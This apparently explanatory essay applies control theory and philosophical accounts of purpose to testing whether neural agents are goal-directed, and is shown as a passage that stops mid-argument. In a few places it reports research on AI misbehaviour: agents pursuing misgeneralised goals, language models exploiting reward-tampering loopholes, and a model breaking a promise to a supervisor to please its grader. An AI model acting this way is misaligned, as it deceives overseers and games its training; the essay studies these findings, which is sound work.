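# Can control theory test whether a neural agent is goal-directed?

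## Feedback loops, disturbances and trained agents

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that deals with systems that hold some quantity near a target value despite outside disturbances. Examples include a car's cruise control and the regulation of sugar in human blood. These systems use negative feedback, and in 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed calling behaviour purposeful when negative feedback corrects it. Their idea suggests that we can test a system for purpose without access to anyone's thoughts, by disturbing the system and observing what it restores.

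Whether such a test would work on a neural agent is an open question. A neural agent is an artificial neural network that takes in observations and puts out actions, for example in a video game or on an office computer. The test would have to show how goal-directed the agent is, and towards what. Goal-directedness here means the degree to which the organisation of a system's behaviour serves to bring about or keep a particular outcome. Researchers have no established method for attributing goals to agents, and Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from this gap in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

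The answer matters because developers can test an agent in only a limited number of situations. If the situation changes enough, an agent that has only learned habits will probably do something useless, while one that pursues an outcome will keep pursuing it and look for another way if the usual one is blocked. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, the psychologist Richard Marken retells a comparison that William James made in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet, but a card in front of the magnet stops the filings, whereas Romeo will get over a wall to reach her. Anyone who knows what Romeo is after can predict where he will end up, though not by which route. A guard who has only seen him use the gate will be unprepared for him to climb the wall. Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect such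 predictions to matter more as agents come to need less training data, because their behaviour on complex tasks will then depend more on how they generalise to situations unlike any in training.

### How a thermostat holds a temperature

A thermostat has a *set point*, the temperature on its dial, which engineers also call the reference. A sensor measures the room's temperature. The difference between the set point and the measurement is the *error*, which drives the *action*, in this case heating. Anything else that would change the temperature, such as an open window, a cold night or a dozen guests, is a *disturbance*. The feedback is negative because the action reduces the error that caused it. (When a microphone howls, the feedback is positive because each pass round the loop makes the sound louder.) The room's temperature is the *controlled variable*, the quantity that the system acts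 to keep near its set point. The thermostat responds only to the temperature, not to what changed it, so it can deal with disturbances its designer never thought of.

Many household thermostats only switch the heating on and off. The algebra is easier for a heater whose output rises in proportion to the error. Let *r* be the set point and *x* the temperature of the room. Let *u* be the number of degrees that the heater contributes and *d* the number that the disturbance contributes. Then

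x = u + d

u = G(r − x)

The number *G* is the *loop gain*, which measures how strongly the loop responds to a given error. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = Gr − Gx + d. Collecting the terms in *x* on one side gives (1 + G)x = Gr + d, and so

x = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

With a gain of 9, a set point of 20 and no disturbance, the room settles at 180/10, or 18 degrees. A warm spell that would heat an unregulated room by 10 degrees raises *x* by only 1, to 190/10, or 19 degrees. The heater's contribution drops from 18 degrees to 9, which cancels nine tenths of the warm spell. Engineers use the term *disturbance rejection* for keeping the effect of a disturbance smaller than it would be without the system's action. The fraction of a disturbance that gets through is 1/(1 + G), so a gain of 99 would let through a tenth of a degree of these 10 degrees, and a gain of zero would let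 through all of them.

This makes control easy to overlook. The heater's output rises as the weather gets colder and falls as it gets warmer, while the thermometer reading hardly changes. Marken treats this inverse relation between output and disturbance as one of two signs of a working control system. The other is that what the system senses stays close to its reference. The evidence of control is that the disturbance's expected effect is missing, so an observer has to know how far the disturbance would have moved the temperature on its own.

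The room in the example settles at 18 degrees although the dial is set to 20. The heater runs only while there is an error, so some error has to remain. An observer who took the resting temperature for the set point would be wrong by two degrees. A controller that also responds to the error accumulated over time can remove the remaining error.

An observer can read a thermostat's set point from its dial. Studies of pilots and gunners usually treat the set point as external too, supplied by the task. Marken works in perceptual control theory, which places the set point, or reference, inside the organism, where the researcher has to infer it from behaviour. The theory also holds that a system controls its own sensed version of a quantity. For example, a lamp under a thermostat's sensor will keep the sensor at the right temperature while the room stays cold. A neural network, like an organism,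 has no dial to read. Perceptual control theorists have a procedure for such cases, called the test for the controlled variable.

### Acting blind, acting early and acting late

A heater on a timer can also keep a room comfortable. Its action is *open-loop*, meaning it runs to its end without being corrected by its results. In the equations, *u* is now a fixed number, so a disturbance of 10 moves *x* by 10. On a mild day with no unexpected disturbances, a well-set timer and a thermostat could produce the same temperature all afternoon, and nobody could tell from the temperature record which one was controlling the heater.

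*Feedforward* action lies somewhere between. A heating system with a thermometer on the outside wall can turn itself up when the night grows cold, before the room has lost any heat. Feedback can't do that, because it needs an error before it acts. But feedforward depends on a good model of the house. If the walls leak more heat than the designer assumed, the correction will be the wrong size. Feedforward also handles only the disturbances that the system measures, so the outside thermometer won't help if someone opens a window. Many real systems combine feedforward with feedback. An agent may have learned a ready-made response to a familiar disturbance, so testing it with one gives weaker evidence about whether it is correcting its results than testing it with a new kind of disturbance.

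The algebra above assumes that the heater responds at once. Suppose instead that it sets its output once an hour, from a reading an hour old, still with a gain of 9. If the room is 1 degree above its settling temperature, the heater overcorrects, and the room is 9 degrees below that temperature an hour later and 81 degrees above it an hour after that. A real heater would reach its limits long before then, but real systems can show the same growing swings, which engineers call instability. With a gain below 1, the swings would die away. Flach, in *Control with an Eye for Perception*, a review of control theory for psychologists, explains that the effect of a delay depends on how fast the signal changes. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the wrong way, and if the gain is also high, the error grows. Pilots sometimes make an aircraft oscillate like this by reacting too strongly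 for the lag in its controls.

A good controller therefore has high gain for slow disturbances and low gain for fast ones, so it does not correct the fast ones. An agent that fails to correct a rapid series of pushes may still be pursuing a goal, since the tester may just have pushed too quickly.

### What reward does, and what the agent ends up pursuing

Unlike a thermostat, a neural agent is not given a set point by its builder. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large number of adjustable values that are set by training. The resulting rule, which maps observations to actions, is the agent's *policy*. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.

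In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a number, the *reward*. The training algorithm then changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely in similar situations. The designer chooses what earns reward, such as collecting a coin or writing a program that passes its checks. After training, the weights typically stay fixed, and the policy runs whether or not anyone still computes the reward.

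In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained agent's goal is reward, or whatever the reward was meant to stand for. In this account, reward shapes the network, but the finished network need not aim at it. Suppose an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and that place holds the only red object around. Training then selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching the place and reaching red objects, so the training record alone can't show which of these the agent has come to pursue.

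*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem in a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles and earns a reward only for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a related experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its reward had favoured colour over shape.

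"Move right" is a guess about the CoinRun agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent drawn to tall walls would have behaved the same way at first, so they needed further experiments to distinguish the two, and these favoured "move right". The agent went after the coin far more often when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels.

They call this failure goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the term to any learned system, whether or not it learned from reward, and add the condition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. The distinction matters in practice because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use everything it has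 learned to reach states its designers would never have accepted.

From here on, *reward* means the training signal and *goal* means the outcome, if there is one, that the agent's behaviour serves. The two can coincide, but an agent can also pursue the reward itself and neglect the task it was meant to encourage. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models trained in four games, each with a built-in loophole, such as a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being instructed to.

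### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network that produces text, one piece at a time, from the text it has so far. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act. The model reads a task and writes a request, such as to search the web or run some code. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This repeats until the task is done or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Anthropic's guide for software developers, *Building effective agents*, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, with feedback from the environment. It contrasts them with workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance.

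The policy of such an agent takes the whole text so far as input and outputs the next request. Arghal and colleagues studied a small case in which they gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time.

The tool loop resembles the thermostat's loop, but it guarantees only that results come back to the model. An agent that reads an error message and repeats the same command receives feedback but still behaves open-loop. Some workflows also differ from the timer. Anthropic counts as a workflow a design in which one model call criticises a draft and another revises it, repeatedly, which is a form of feedback. To find out whether a system uses feedback, someone has to interfere with it and watch what it does.

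### What a usable test has to specify

A test is *operational* when its description says what to do, what to measure and how to read the result, so that two people who disagree about whether thermostats have purposes should still get the same number from it. A test is *graded* when it returns an amount. It is easy to design a test of the proportional heater that is both. The tester does something that would cool the unregulated room by 10 degrees, then measures how far the temperature falls with the heater regulating it. If it falls by 1 degree, one tenth of the disturbance got through, so 1 + G equals 10 and the gain, G, is 9. Researchers who study human operators have long used graded scores of this kind. Flach lists time on target, which is the share of a trial that a person spends within the target's boundaries, and root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared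 deviation from the target and so gives large misses more weight.

Such scores depend on ability as well as goals. In the grid experiment, the agent chose the best move less often as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, even though its instructions named the same goal. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. A tester has to separate the two, for example by first checking that the agent can do what the goal requires.

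Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example of an operational, graded measure for a language model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The study tests whether a model follows its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training, or the people it works for. Both sorts of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what those people want, so the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

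The model was OpenAI's o3, at two points in a training run that included no safety training. Early in the run, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. Late in the run, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Early in the run, both copies broke the promise less often than the untouched model did. The researchers suspect that so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing the two copies with each other, rather than with the untouched model, largely removes that effect.

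Højmark and colleagues use this procedure to define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about the grader. Each score applies to a stated range of inputs. The same model might attend to graders in coding tasks and ignore them in ordinary conversation. Their measure gives the same score to a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and to one that seeks approval only to avoid modification.

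## How the cyberneticians defined purpose

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to show anti-aircraft gunners where to aim. A shell takes time to climb, so the device had to predict from tracking data where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the gap between the current state and an intended one.

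In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow turned this idea into a classification of behaviour in general. (Teleology is the study of goals and ends.) The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Over the next two decades, Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel proposed other definitions. These definitions require different measurements when used as tests.

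### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues treat any object as a closed box. The *input* is any outside event that changes the object, and the *output* is any change the object makes in its surroundings. They leave the inside of the box to a separate kind of study, which they call functional. An observer outside the box can describe both a torpedo and a cat as chasing something, even though their internal workings have little in common.

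The cyberneticians start by separating active from passive behaviour according to the source of its energy. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because it steers but lets the air carry it. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy of its output, perhaps from a store it filled long before. To apply this distinction, an observer would have to draw up an energy budget and check whether the event that set off the behaviour also powered it.

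"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) classes active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise as random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful under this definition because, although the clock is orderly and serves its owner's purposes, it doesn't move towards a final condition. A gun is also excluded, because the person holding it supplies the target and can equally well fire at random. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour is purposeful because reaching the target is part of how the torpedo works.

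What the designer wants therefore doesn't determine a machine's purpose. This makes the definition suitable for studying trained agents, which may pursue something other than what their designers rewarded, as the CoinRun agent did. To apply it, an observer has to name a final condition and record how often the behaviour ends there. The wording fits a torpedo better than a thermostat, because a steady temperature is not a relation to another object. A looser phrase later in the paper, "the final state interpreted as the purpose", covers both.

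Next they divide purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. In behaviour with feedback, which they also call *teleological*, signals from the goal change what the object does as it acts. The torpedo turns when the ship turns. A snake's strike at a frog does not use feedback, because it is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles to correct it. An observer can tell the two kinds apart by moving the target after the object has started to act.

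This part of the scheme led Wiener, Bigelow and Rosenblueth to suggest that the main job of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Wiener and Bigelow knew that feedback can cause growing swings in machines, and Wiener asked Rosenblueth, a physiologist, whether any patients show them too. In Wiener's account, retold by Nahas (2025) in *Organisms as Agents*, Rosenblueth knew of such a condition at once. Patients with damage to the cerebellum may show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when they carry a glass of water to their mouth, the hand swings further and further as the glass gets near, and the water spills.

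The cyberneticians' last division is between predictive and non-predictive feedback. An amoeba's feedback is non-predictive because it only follows the source that attracts it. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which they call first-order prediction because the cat has to foresee only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. To tell whether a pursuer is predicting, an observer has to record its heading and compare it with the target's present and later positions.

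### A vague definition and a missing feedback loop

Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition of purposeful behaviour is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". The problem is that it covers behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a final condition, and an observer who is free to choose that condition can interpret almost any behaviour this way. Even the clock, as its spring runs down, could be interpreted as directed to the moment when it stops.

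The cyberneticians justify keeping the concept of purpose by appealing to human experience. Someone who lifts a glass of water decides to bring it to the mouth without deciding how each muscle should move. That may well be right, but the evidence is introspective, and an observer limited to inputs and outputs has no comparable evidence for a snake or a torpedo.

At the end of the paper, they narrow teleological behaviour to purposeful behaviour that depends on the difference between the object's present state and the goal state, which makes it the same as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. An observer can test for this by measuring the error, changing it from outside, and seeing whether the action changes to reduce it.

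The narrower definition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet on the same page they include a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas suggests that they use "feedback" in two ways. On this reading, a signal from the goal has to start any purposeful behaviour, as when the snake sees the frog, but such signals continue to steer the behaviour only if it is teleological. This fits their remark that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". It doesn't fit another of their examples, a machine that is set to hit a shining object but can't sense light. The person who aimed the machine has seen the object, but no signal from the object ever reaches the machine itself.

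The snake can adjust its aim if the frog moves before the strike, but not if it moves during the strike. Testers who report whether an agent corrected for a disturbance should therefore also report when the disturbance came. A language-model agent that writes a long program in one go, like the snake in mid-strike, can't adjust until it runs the program and reads the result.

In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener revised the classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, and gave the movement of a compass as an example. A system no longer needed its own source of energy to count as purposeful.

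### Perry's thermostat

The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had set out much the same thesis in 1917. Perry's examples were the thermostat and the governor of a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed steady by controlling how much steam enters. He used the term *compensatory adjustment* for what they do: something disturbs the system, and the system responds with a change that cancels the effect. His formula was

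E + R = C

where *E* is the action of the environment, *R* is the system's response and *C* is a constant. Perry added that the environment must vary independently of the system, and that the response must draw on the system's own reserve of energy, which the disturbance only releases. The second requirement is close to what Rosenblueth and colleagues later called active behaviour.

Perry contrasted the thermostat with a candle flame. A flame bent by the wind does nothing to oppose it and returns to its old shape only when the wind drops. A thermostat turns up the heating while an open window is still cooling the room. To tell them apart, a tester should keep the disturbance going and see whether the affected quantity recovers anyway. One trial isn't enough, because Perry's proof of a restoring mechanism was that its action is "regularly complementary to varying disturbances".

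Applying the formula means measuring *E* and *R* separately and checking that they always add up to the same *C*. The proportional heater with a gain of 9 would narrowly fail, because it cancels only nine tenths of a disturbance. Using the formula on a real system therefore requires some tolerance.

Unlike the cyberneticians, Perry was reluctant to call any of this purpose. He granted that doing so would not be nonsense, but he considered the thermostat automatic because its response follows from the disturbance by a fixed rule. He preferred to reserve the word for behaviour that the system can modify and that occurs *because* of its result. To test for that, one would have to change an action's result and see whether the system stops taking the action. A trained network with fixed weights looks automatic by Perry's standard, since its inputs determine the probability of each action. But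 if those inputs include a record of earlier results, the network can still drop an action that has stopped working, so it isn't obvious whether Perry would call its behaviour purposive.

Wiener knew Perry from Harvard and later corresponded with him, but Nahas finds only limited and circumstantial evidence that such philosophers influenced the cyberneticians.

### Sommerhoff's matching pairs

Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defines a relation called *directive correlation*, which links a response to the circumstances it has to deal with. Wallenmaier's *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function* (1973) illustrates it with sweating. Hotter air causes heat to build up in the body, but it also makes the person sweat more, so the body's internal temperature stays normal.

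The air temperature is the *coenetic variable*, the common cause that acts on both sides. Call the warming effect on the body *E*, the sweating *R* and the normal internal temperature *G*. The common cause comes first, then *E* and *R* at the same time, then *G*. Sommerhoff calls *R* directively correlated with *E*, with respect to *G*, if two conditions hold:

- When the common cause varies within some set of values, both *E* and *R* vary with it.
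- Each value of *R* leads to *G* when it occurs with the value of *E* that belongs to it, and with no other.

The words "with no other" rule out cases in which *G* would have happened anyway. Heavy sweating keeps the body's temperature normal on a hot day but would chill it on a cold one. To check this, a physiologist would have to deliberately mismatch the sweating and the surrounding temperature, for example by giving someone in a cold room a drug that causes sweating. If the person's internal temperature stayed normal, the amount of sweating could not have been what kept it normal.

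Sommerhoff's definition does not require feedback. In the heating system with a thermometer on the outside wall, a cold night causes both the loss of heat and the extra heating, and the two match if the designer has calculated correctly. The definition therefore covers feedforward systems like this one, which Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude from their teleological class.

### Persistence and plasticity

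Braithwaite's 1953 account relies on *plasticity*, a system's capacity to reach the same goal from different starting points or by different routes. Tugby explains in *Teleology* that, for Braithwaite, a different starting point can be an entirely different set of environmental conditions as well as another position in the same environment. A rat that finds the food from every corner of one maze shows some plasticity, and it shows more if it can also find the food in mazes with other layouts.

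The companion idea is *persistence*. A persistent system gets back on course after being pushed off it, and takes another route if the first is blocked. The biologist E. S. Russell had described both features in 1945. In the passage that appears in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, Russell observes that action usually continues until the animal reaches the goal and then stops, that an animal may try other methods when one fails, and that "the end-state is more constant than the method". This last remark suggests a measurement that compares how much the end states differ across many runs with how much the routes differ.

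Plasticity and persistence need different experiments. To test for plasticity, the tester changes the starting conditions and then leaves the system alone. To test for persistence, the tester interferes after the system has started. The striking snake can hit frogs from many positions but can't correct a strike, so it is plastic but not persistent. A thermostat is persistent because it keeps correcting the temperature, but with a single heater it has only one way to do so.

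Both features are relative to a goal that the tester has named in advance. The CoinRun agent was plastic with respect to the end of the level, but much less so with respect to the coin. The tester also has to try starting points that were not in the agent's training, because an agent that had memorised a separate path for each training start would otherwise look plastic.

### Nagel's scheme and the water in the blood

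Nagel drew heavily on Sommerhoff in *The Structure of Science* (1961), but described the system by its parts. Suppose a system *S* has parts *A*, *B* and *C*, whose states determine whether *S* is in its goal state, *G*. Nagel gives each part a state variable, and the values of these variables together describe the state of *S*. A *primary variation* is a change in one variable that would take *S* out of *G* if the others stayed the same. The system is *directively organised* towards *G* if, after a primary variation, the other parts change so that *S* is later in *G* or moving towards it.

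A toy example adapted from Wallenmaier shows how this works. *A*, *B* and *C* can each be 1, 2 or 3, and the system is in *G* whenever all three are equal. It starts at (1, 1, 1), and then *A* changes to 2. If *B* and *C* stayed at 1, the state would be (2, 1, 1), which is outside *G*. But they also change to 2, so the state is (2, 2, 2), which is in *G*. *A* keeps its new value, and the rest of the system adjusts to it.

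The *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* describes one of Nagel's own examples, in which the body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. The scheme applies to this example as follows.

| Element of the scheme | In the blood example |
|---|---|
| System *S* | The human body |
| Goal state *G* | Blood that is about 90 per cent water |
| State variable of *A* | The amount of water entering the blood |
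| State variable of *B* | The activity of the kidneys |
| State variable of *C* | The activity of the muscles and skin |
| Primary variation | The person drinks a litre of water |
| Compensation | The kidneys remove more water, or the muscles and skin change what they take up or give off |

To run this test, a physiologist first has to decide how far from 90 per cent still counts as *G*, and how long the body may take to return to that range. The physiologist must also know what a litre of water would do to the blood if the kidneys, muscles and skin carried on as before, because otherwise they cannot tell whether drinking it was a primary variation. They then try larger and larger gains and losses of water until the body no longer recovers.

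The amounts from which the system does recover form a range, which Nagel labels K_A, with the subscript naming the variable. In the toy case, if *B* and *C* could follow *A* to 2 but not to 3, the range would contain only 1 and 2. Nagel saw that this makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. The wider the range, the less *G* depends on what happens to *A*, and he proposed that a measure of the range could define the "degree of directive organization" with respect to *A*. Tugby finds the same view in Braithwaite and in Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 paper. All of them held that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, so there is no need to set a minimum number of disturbances that a system must withstand.

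The range is a different quantity from loop gain. Suppose two proportional heaters each have a gain of 9 and a set point of 20, so that the room normally settles at 18 degrees. One can warm the room by at most 27 degrees and the other by at most 45. Suppose also that the goal *G* is any room temperature from 15 to 21. The weaker heater keeps the room in *G* when the outside temperature drops by up to 12 degrees, and the stronger one when it drops by up to 30. In mild weather the two behave identically, since each reduces every disturbance to a tenth of its size. If *G* were only 17 to 19, both would fail once the drop exceeded 10 degrees. The degree of goal-directedness that a tester reports therefore depends partly on how strictly the goal is defined.

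The range also depends on the variable. A body may cope with large changes in water but only small changes in salt, and Nagel gives no rule for combining the two ranges into one number. Wallenmaier also objects that Nagel's and Sommerhoff's schemes fit only systems that compensate perfectly. Bodies send many of their signals through the bloodstream, where they will probably reach their target but may not, and the correction is often incomplete. If an agent recovers from the same push nine times out of ten, that push is neither inside nor outside Nagel's range, so a tester would have to report how often the agent recovers as well as what it recovers from.

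### Behaviour or mechanism

These definitions belong to two traditions. In the behavioural tradition, a system is goal-directed because of what it does under various conditions, whatever it has inside. Tugby points out that this lets researchers identify a system's goal before they know the functions of its parts, by disturbing the whole system and watching where it ends up. Many philosophers hold that a part's function is its contribution to the system's goal, so using the functions to identify the goal would be circular.

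In the other tradition, a system also needs the right kind of mechanism to count as goal-directed. Philosophers added this requirement after critics, including Richard Taylor in 1950, objected that a pendulum would qualify by behavior alone, since it returns to its lowest point. One response was to require a negative feedback loop, with something that works as a sensor and a path from the sensor to the action. Nagel required that the variables be independent of one another.

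The cyberneticians and later philosophers define negative feedback differently. Rosenblueth and colleagues define it by inputs and outputs alone, as signals from the goal changing the action so as to reduce the error. For later philosophers, it is a structure that one could find by taking the system apart. Tugby borrows words from the 1943 paper to describe this structure as a loop that returns some of the output energy as input. That is the broad engineering sense of feedback, which Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside because it also covers amplifiers with positive feedback. A researcher who traces a path from output back to input still has to check that the returning signal reduces the error.

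At the end of the 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues write that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality". This is odd, because teleology had a bad name for seeming to make a future event the cause of a present one, and they could have answered that the error driving the action exists in the present. The same split between function and behaviour may explain the remark. Nahas thinks they most likely meant that causes belong to the functional study of a system's insides, and purposes to the study of its behaviour.

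A behavioural tester can often learn something about mechanism by choosing the disturbances well. Opening a window would distinguish a thermostat from the heating system with the outside thermometer. But the tester can try only a limited number of disturbances, and two different mechanisms may respond alike to all of them. To apply the mechanistic criterion directly, a researcher would disconnect the sensor and see whether the correction stops. In a thermostat, that means cutting a wire. A researcher can read every weight in a neural network, but the weights are unlabelled, so the researcher must first find out which internal activity, if any, registers the error.

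## Why a marble in a bowl seems to pass

A marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, so it is plastic. If someone flicks it, it rolls back, so it is also persistent. A pendulum does the same when gusts of wind push it. Hardly anyone believes that a marble or a pendulum has a goal, yet both show the two signs of goal-directedness that Braithwaite and Nagel relied on.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls anything that tends towards a steady state an *equilibrium system*. Some equilibrium systems do seem goal-directed, including Nagel's example of the water in the blood. Bedau's equilibrium problem is to find a condition that includes the blood but excludes the marble. Nagel agreed that the problem needed solving, because a concept that applied to "well nigh all processes" would not separate goal-directed processes from others.

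### Taylor's roulette wheel

Seven years after the cyberneticians' paper, Taylor (1950) argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the earlier paper's definitions admit far too much. The cyberneticians defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that, by this definition, a perfectly still object behaves whenever something moves near it.

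The standard for purpose was just as easy to meet. Rosenblueth and colleagues had given the roulette wheel as an example of a machine designed to have no purpose. As Nahas recounts, Taylor replied that just fixing a weight to the wheel would make it purposeful by their standards. A clock would become purposeful by breaking down at midnight on 1 January, because it would then have reached a final condition.

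A tester can easily rule out the clock by repairing it, restarting it and seeing that it doesn't stop at the same moment twice. Repeating the trial doesn't rule out the wheel, because a weighted wheel tends to stop in the same place however hard someone spins it.

Tugby notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener, in their reply, seem happy to count the wheel as goal-directed, along with the magnetic compass. They no longer required a purposeful system to have its own source of energy, so their definition did not exclude the marble.

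Their reason was that an observer must be able to recognise purpose "from the nature of the act", without studying or guessing at the structure of whatever performs the act. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, opens with their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sensors and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. They were also wary of defining a machine's purpose by its designer's intentions, because a complex weapon could end up hunting targets that nobody intended.

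In a rejoinder the same year, Taylor accepted the complaint that he had never said what he meant by purpose. His own account relied on beliefs and desires, in a sense broad enough to include ones a person never consciously considers. A man whose chair collapses believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Against Rosenblueth and Wiener, Taylor held that it is hard to identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes, because any state in which a process ends can pass for its goal. He also objected that an agent may have a goal that it never reaches.

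A disturbance test partly answers the point about end states, because it checks whether the system restores a state after a push, not just whether it ends there. This excludes the broken clock but not the wheel, the compass or the marble. Taylor's requirement of beliefs and desires would exclude those too, but the tester would then have to detect beliefs and desires in a network, which is at least as hard as detecting goals.

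### A spring that behaves like a feedback loop

The problem goes beyond a few odd examples, because a spring and a feedback loop can respond identically. Take an object on a spring of stiffness 10, meaning that it takes 10 units of force to hold the object one unit from its resting place. A steady push of *d* moves the object until the spring pushes back equally hard. If *x* is the distance it moves, then

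10x = d, so x = d/10

Now take an object on a much softer spring, of stiffness 1. On its own, this spring would let the same push move the object by the full *d*. But a sensor measures how far the object has moved, and a motor pushes it back with 9 units of force for each unit of distance, so the loop gain is 9. The spring and the motor together must balance the push:

x + 9x = d, so x = d/10

A push of 5 moves each object by half a unit. The restoring force on each is always 10 times its displacement, so if both have the same mass and the motor responds instantly, they also move alike from moment to moment, however the push varies. A longer record of their positions wouldn't help an observer tell them apart.

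The stiff spring appears to have a loop gain of 9 when measured against the soft one, and a spring of stiffness 100 would appear to have a gain of 99. The measurement shows how well something resists pushes, but not whether it is correcting anything.

Some feedback loops do behave in ways that a spring can't. A controller that also responds to accumulated error can bring the object all the way back while the push continues, whereas a marble under a steady push rests a little way up the side of the bowl. Delayed feedback can make swings grow instead of dying away as a pendulum's do. A tester with access to the loop could also block its sensor, and the push would then move the object by the full *d*. But a fast proportional controller shows neither full recovery nor growing swings, so their absence doesn't prove that a system is only a spring.

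A trained agent can resemble the marble too. Suppose a network controls a character in an empty corridor and outputs "right" whatever it observes. The character ends up at the right-hand wall from every starting point, and it returns each time the tester drags it away. The character is plastic and persistent with respect to the wall, although the network corrects nothing and the character stops there only because the wall blocks it. The CoinRun agent was more sophisticated, since it had to detect enemies to dodge them. Still, the dodging shows only that the agent used its observations to survive. It could have been pressing "right" by default the rest of the time.

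### Six conditions and their counterexamples

To solve this problem, Nagel required the variables in a goal-directed system to be independent, or *orthogonal*. At any moment, each variable must be able to take any value within certain limits, whatever the values of the others. A simple pendulum fails because the bob's position determines the force that pulls it back. Nagel contrasted this with the Watt governor, whose arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed.

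Nagel left it unclear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau works through six possible conditions, S1 to S6. The simplest, S1, requires at least two independent variables to govern the system. That excludes an ideal pendulum, but not one whose bob hangs from a rubber band, because the band's length changes with the local temperature, which is independent of gravity. It also doesn't exclude a pendulum hanging beneath a drifting balloon, where gravity changes with altitude. Most real pendulums have some extra variable like this, and a marble in a bowl also passes if the bowl is rocking on a pond.

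Counting only restoring forces and requiring at least two independent ones (S2) would still let some pendulums pass. A defender might propose this rule because temperature and altitude do not bring the bob back. The blood passes because the kidneys and muscles both restore its water content. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back.

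S3 also requires the restoring forces to be coordinated. The magnetic pendulum fails because gravity and the magnet are not coordinated. Unfortunately, the system that regulates water in the blood fails too, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond directly only to the amount of water in the blood, not to each other. Bedau adds that certain complex equilibrium systems would still pass.

S4 instead requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones. This excludes every pendulum discussed so far, but it also excludes the proportional heater. With a gain of 9 and a set point of 20, the heater contributes 18 − 0.9*d* degrees, so the disturbance *d* determines its output. Any working regulator's response depends on the disturbance, so S4 would exclude every such regulator.

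Nagel therefore proposed exempting any balance that the system itself brings about (S5). The governor's response matches the engine's speed only because someone has connected the two, and no law of nature links them when they are unconnected. Bedau replies that if the bowl is shattered, nothing returns the marble to its starting place. The balance between disturbing and restoring forces therefore depends on the structure of the bowl, just as the match between the governor's response and the engine's speed depends on the structure of the engine and governor.

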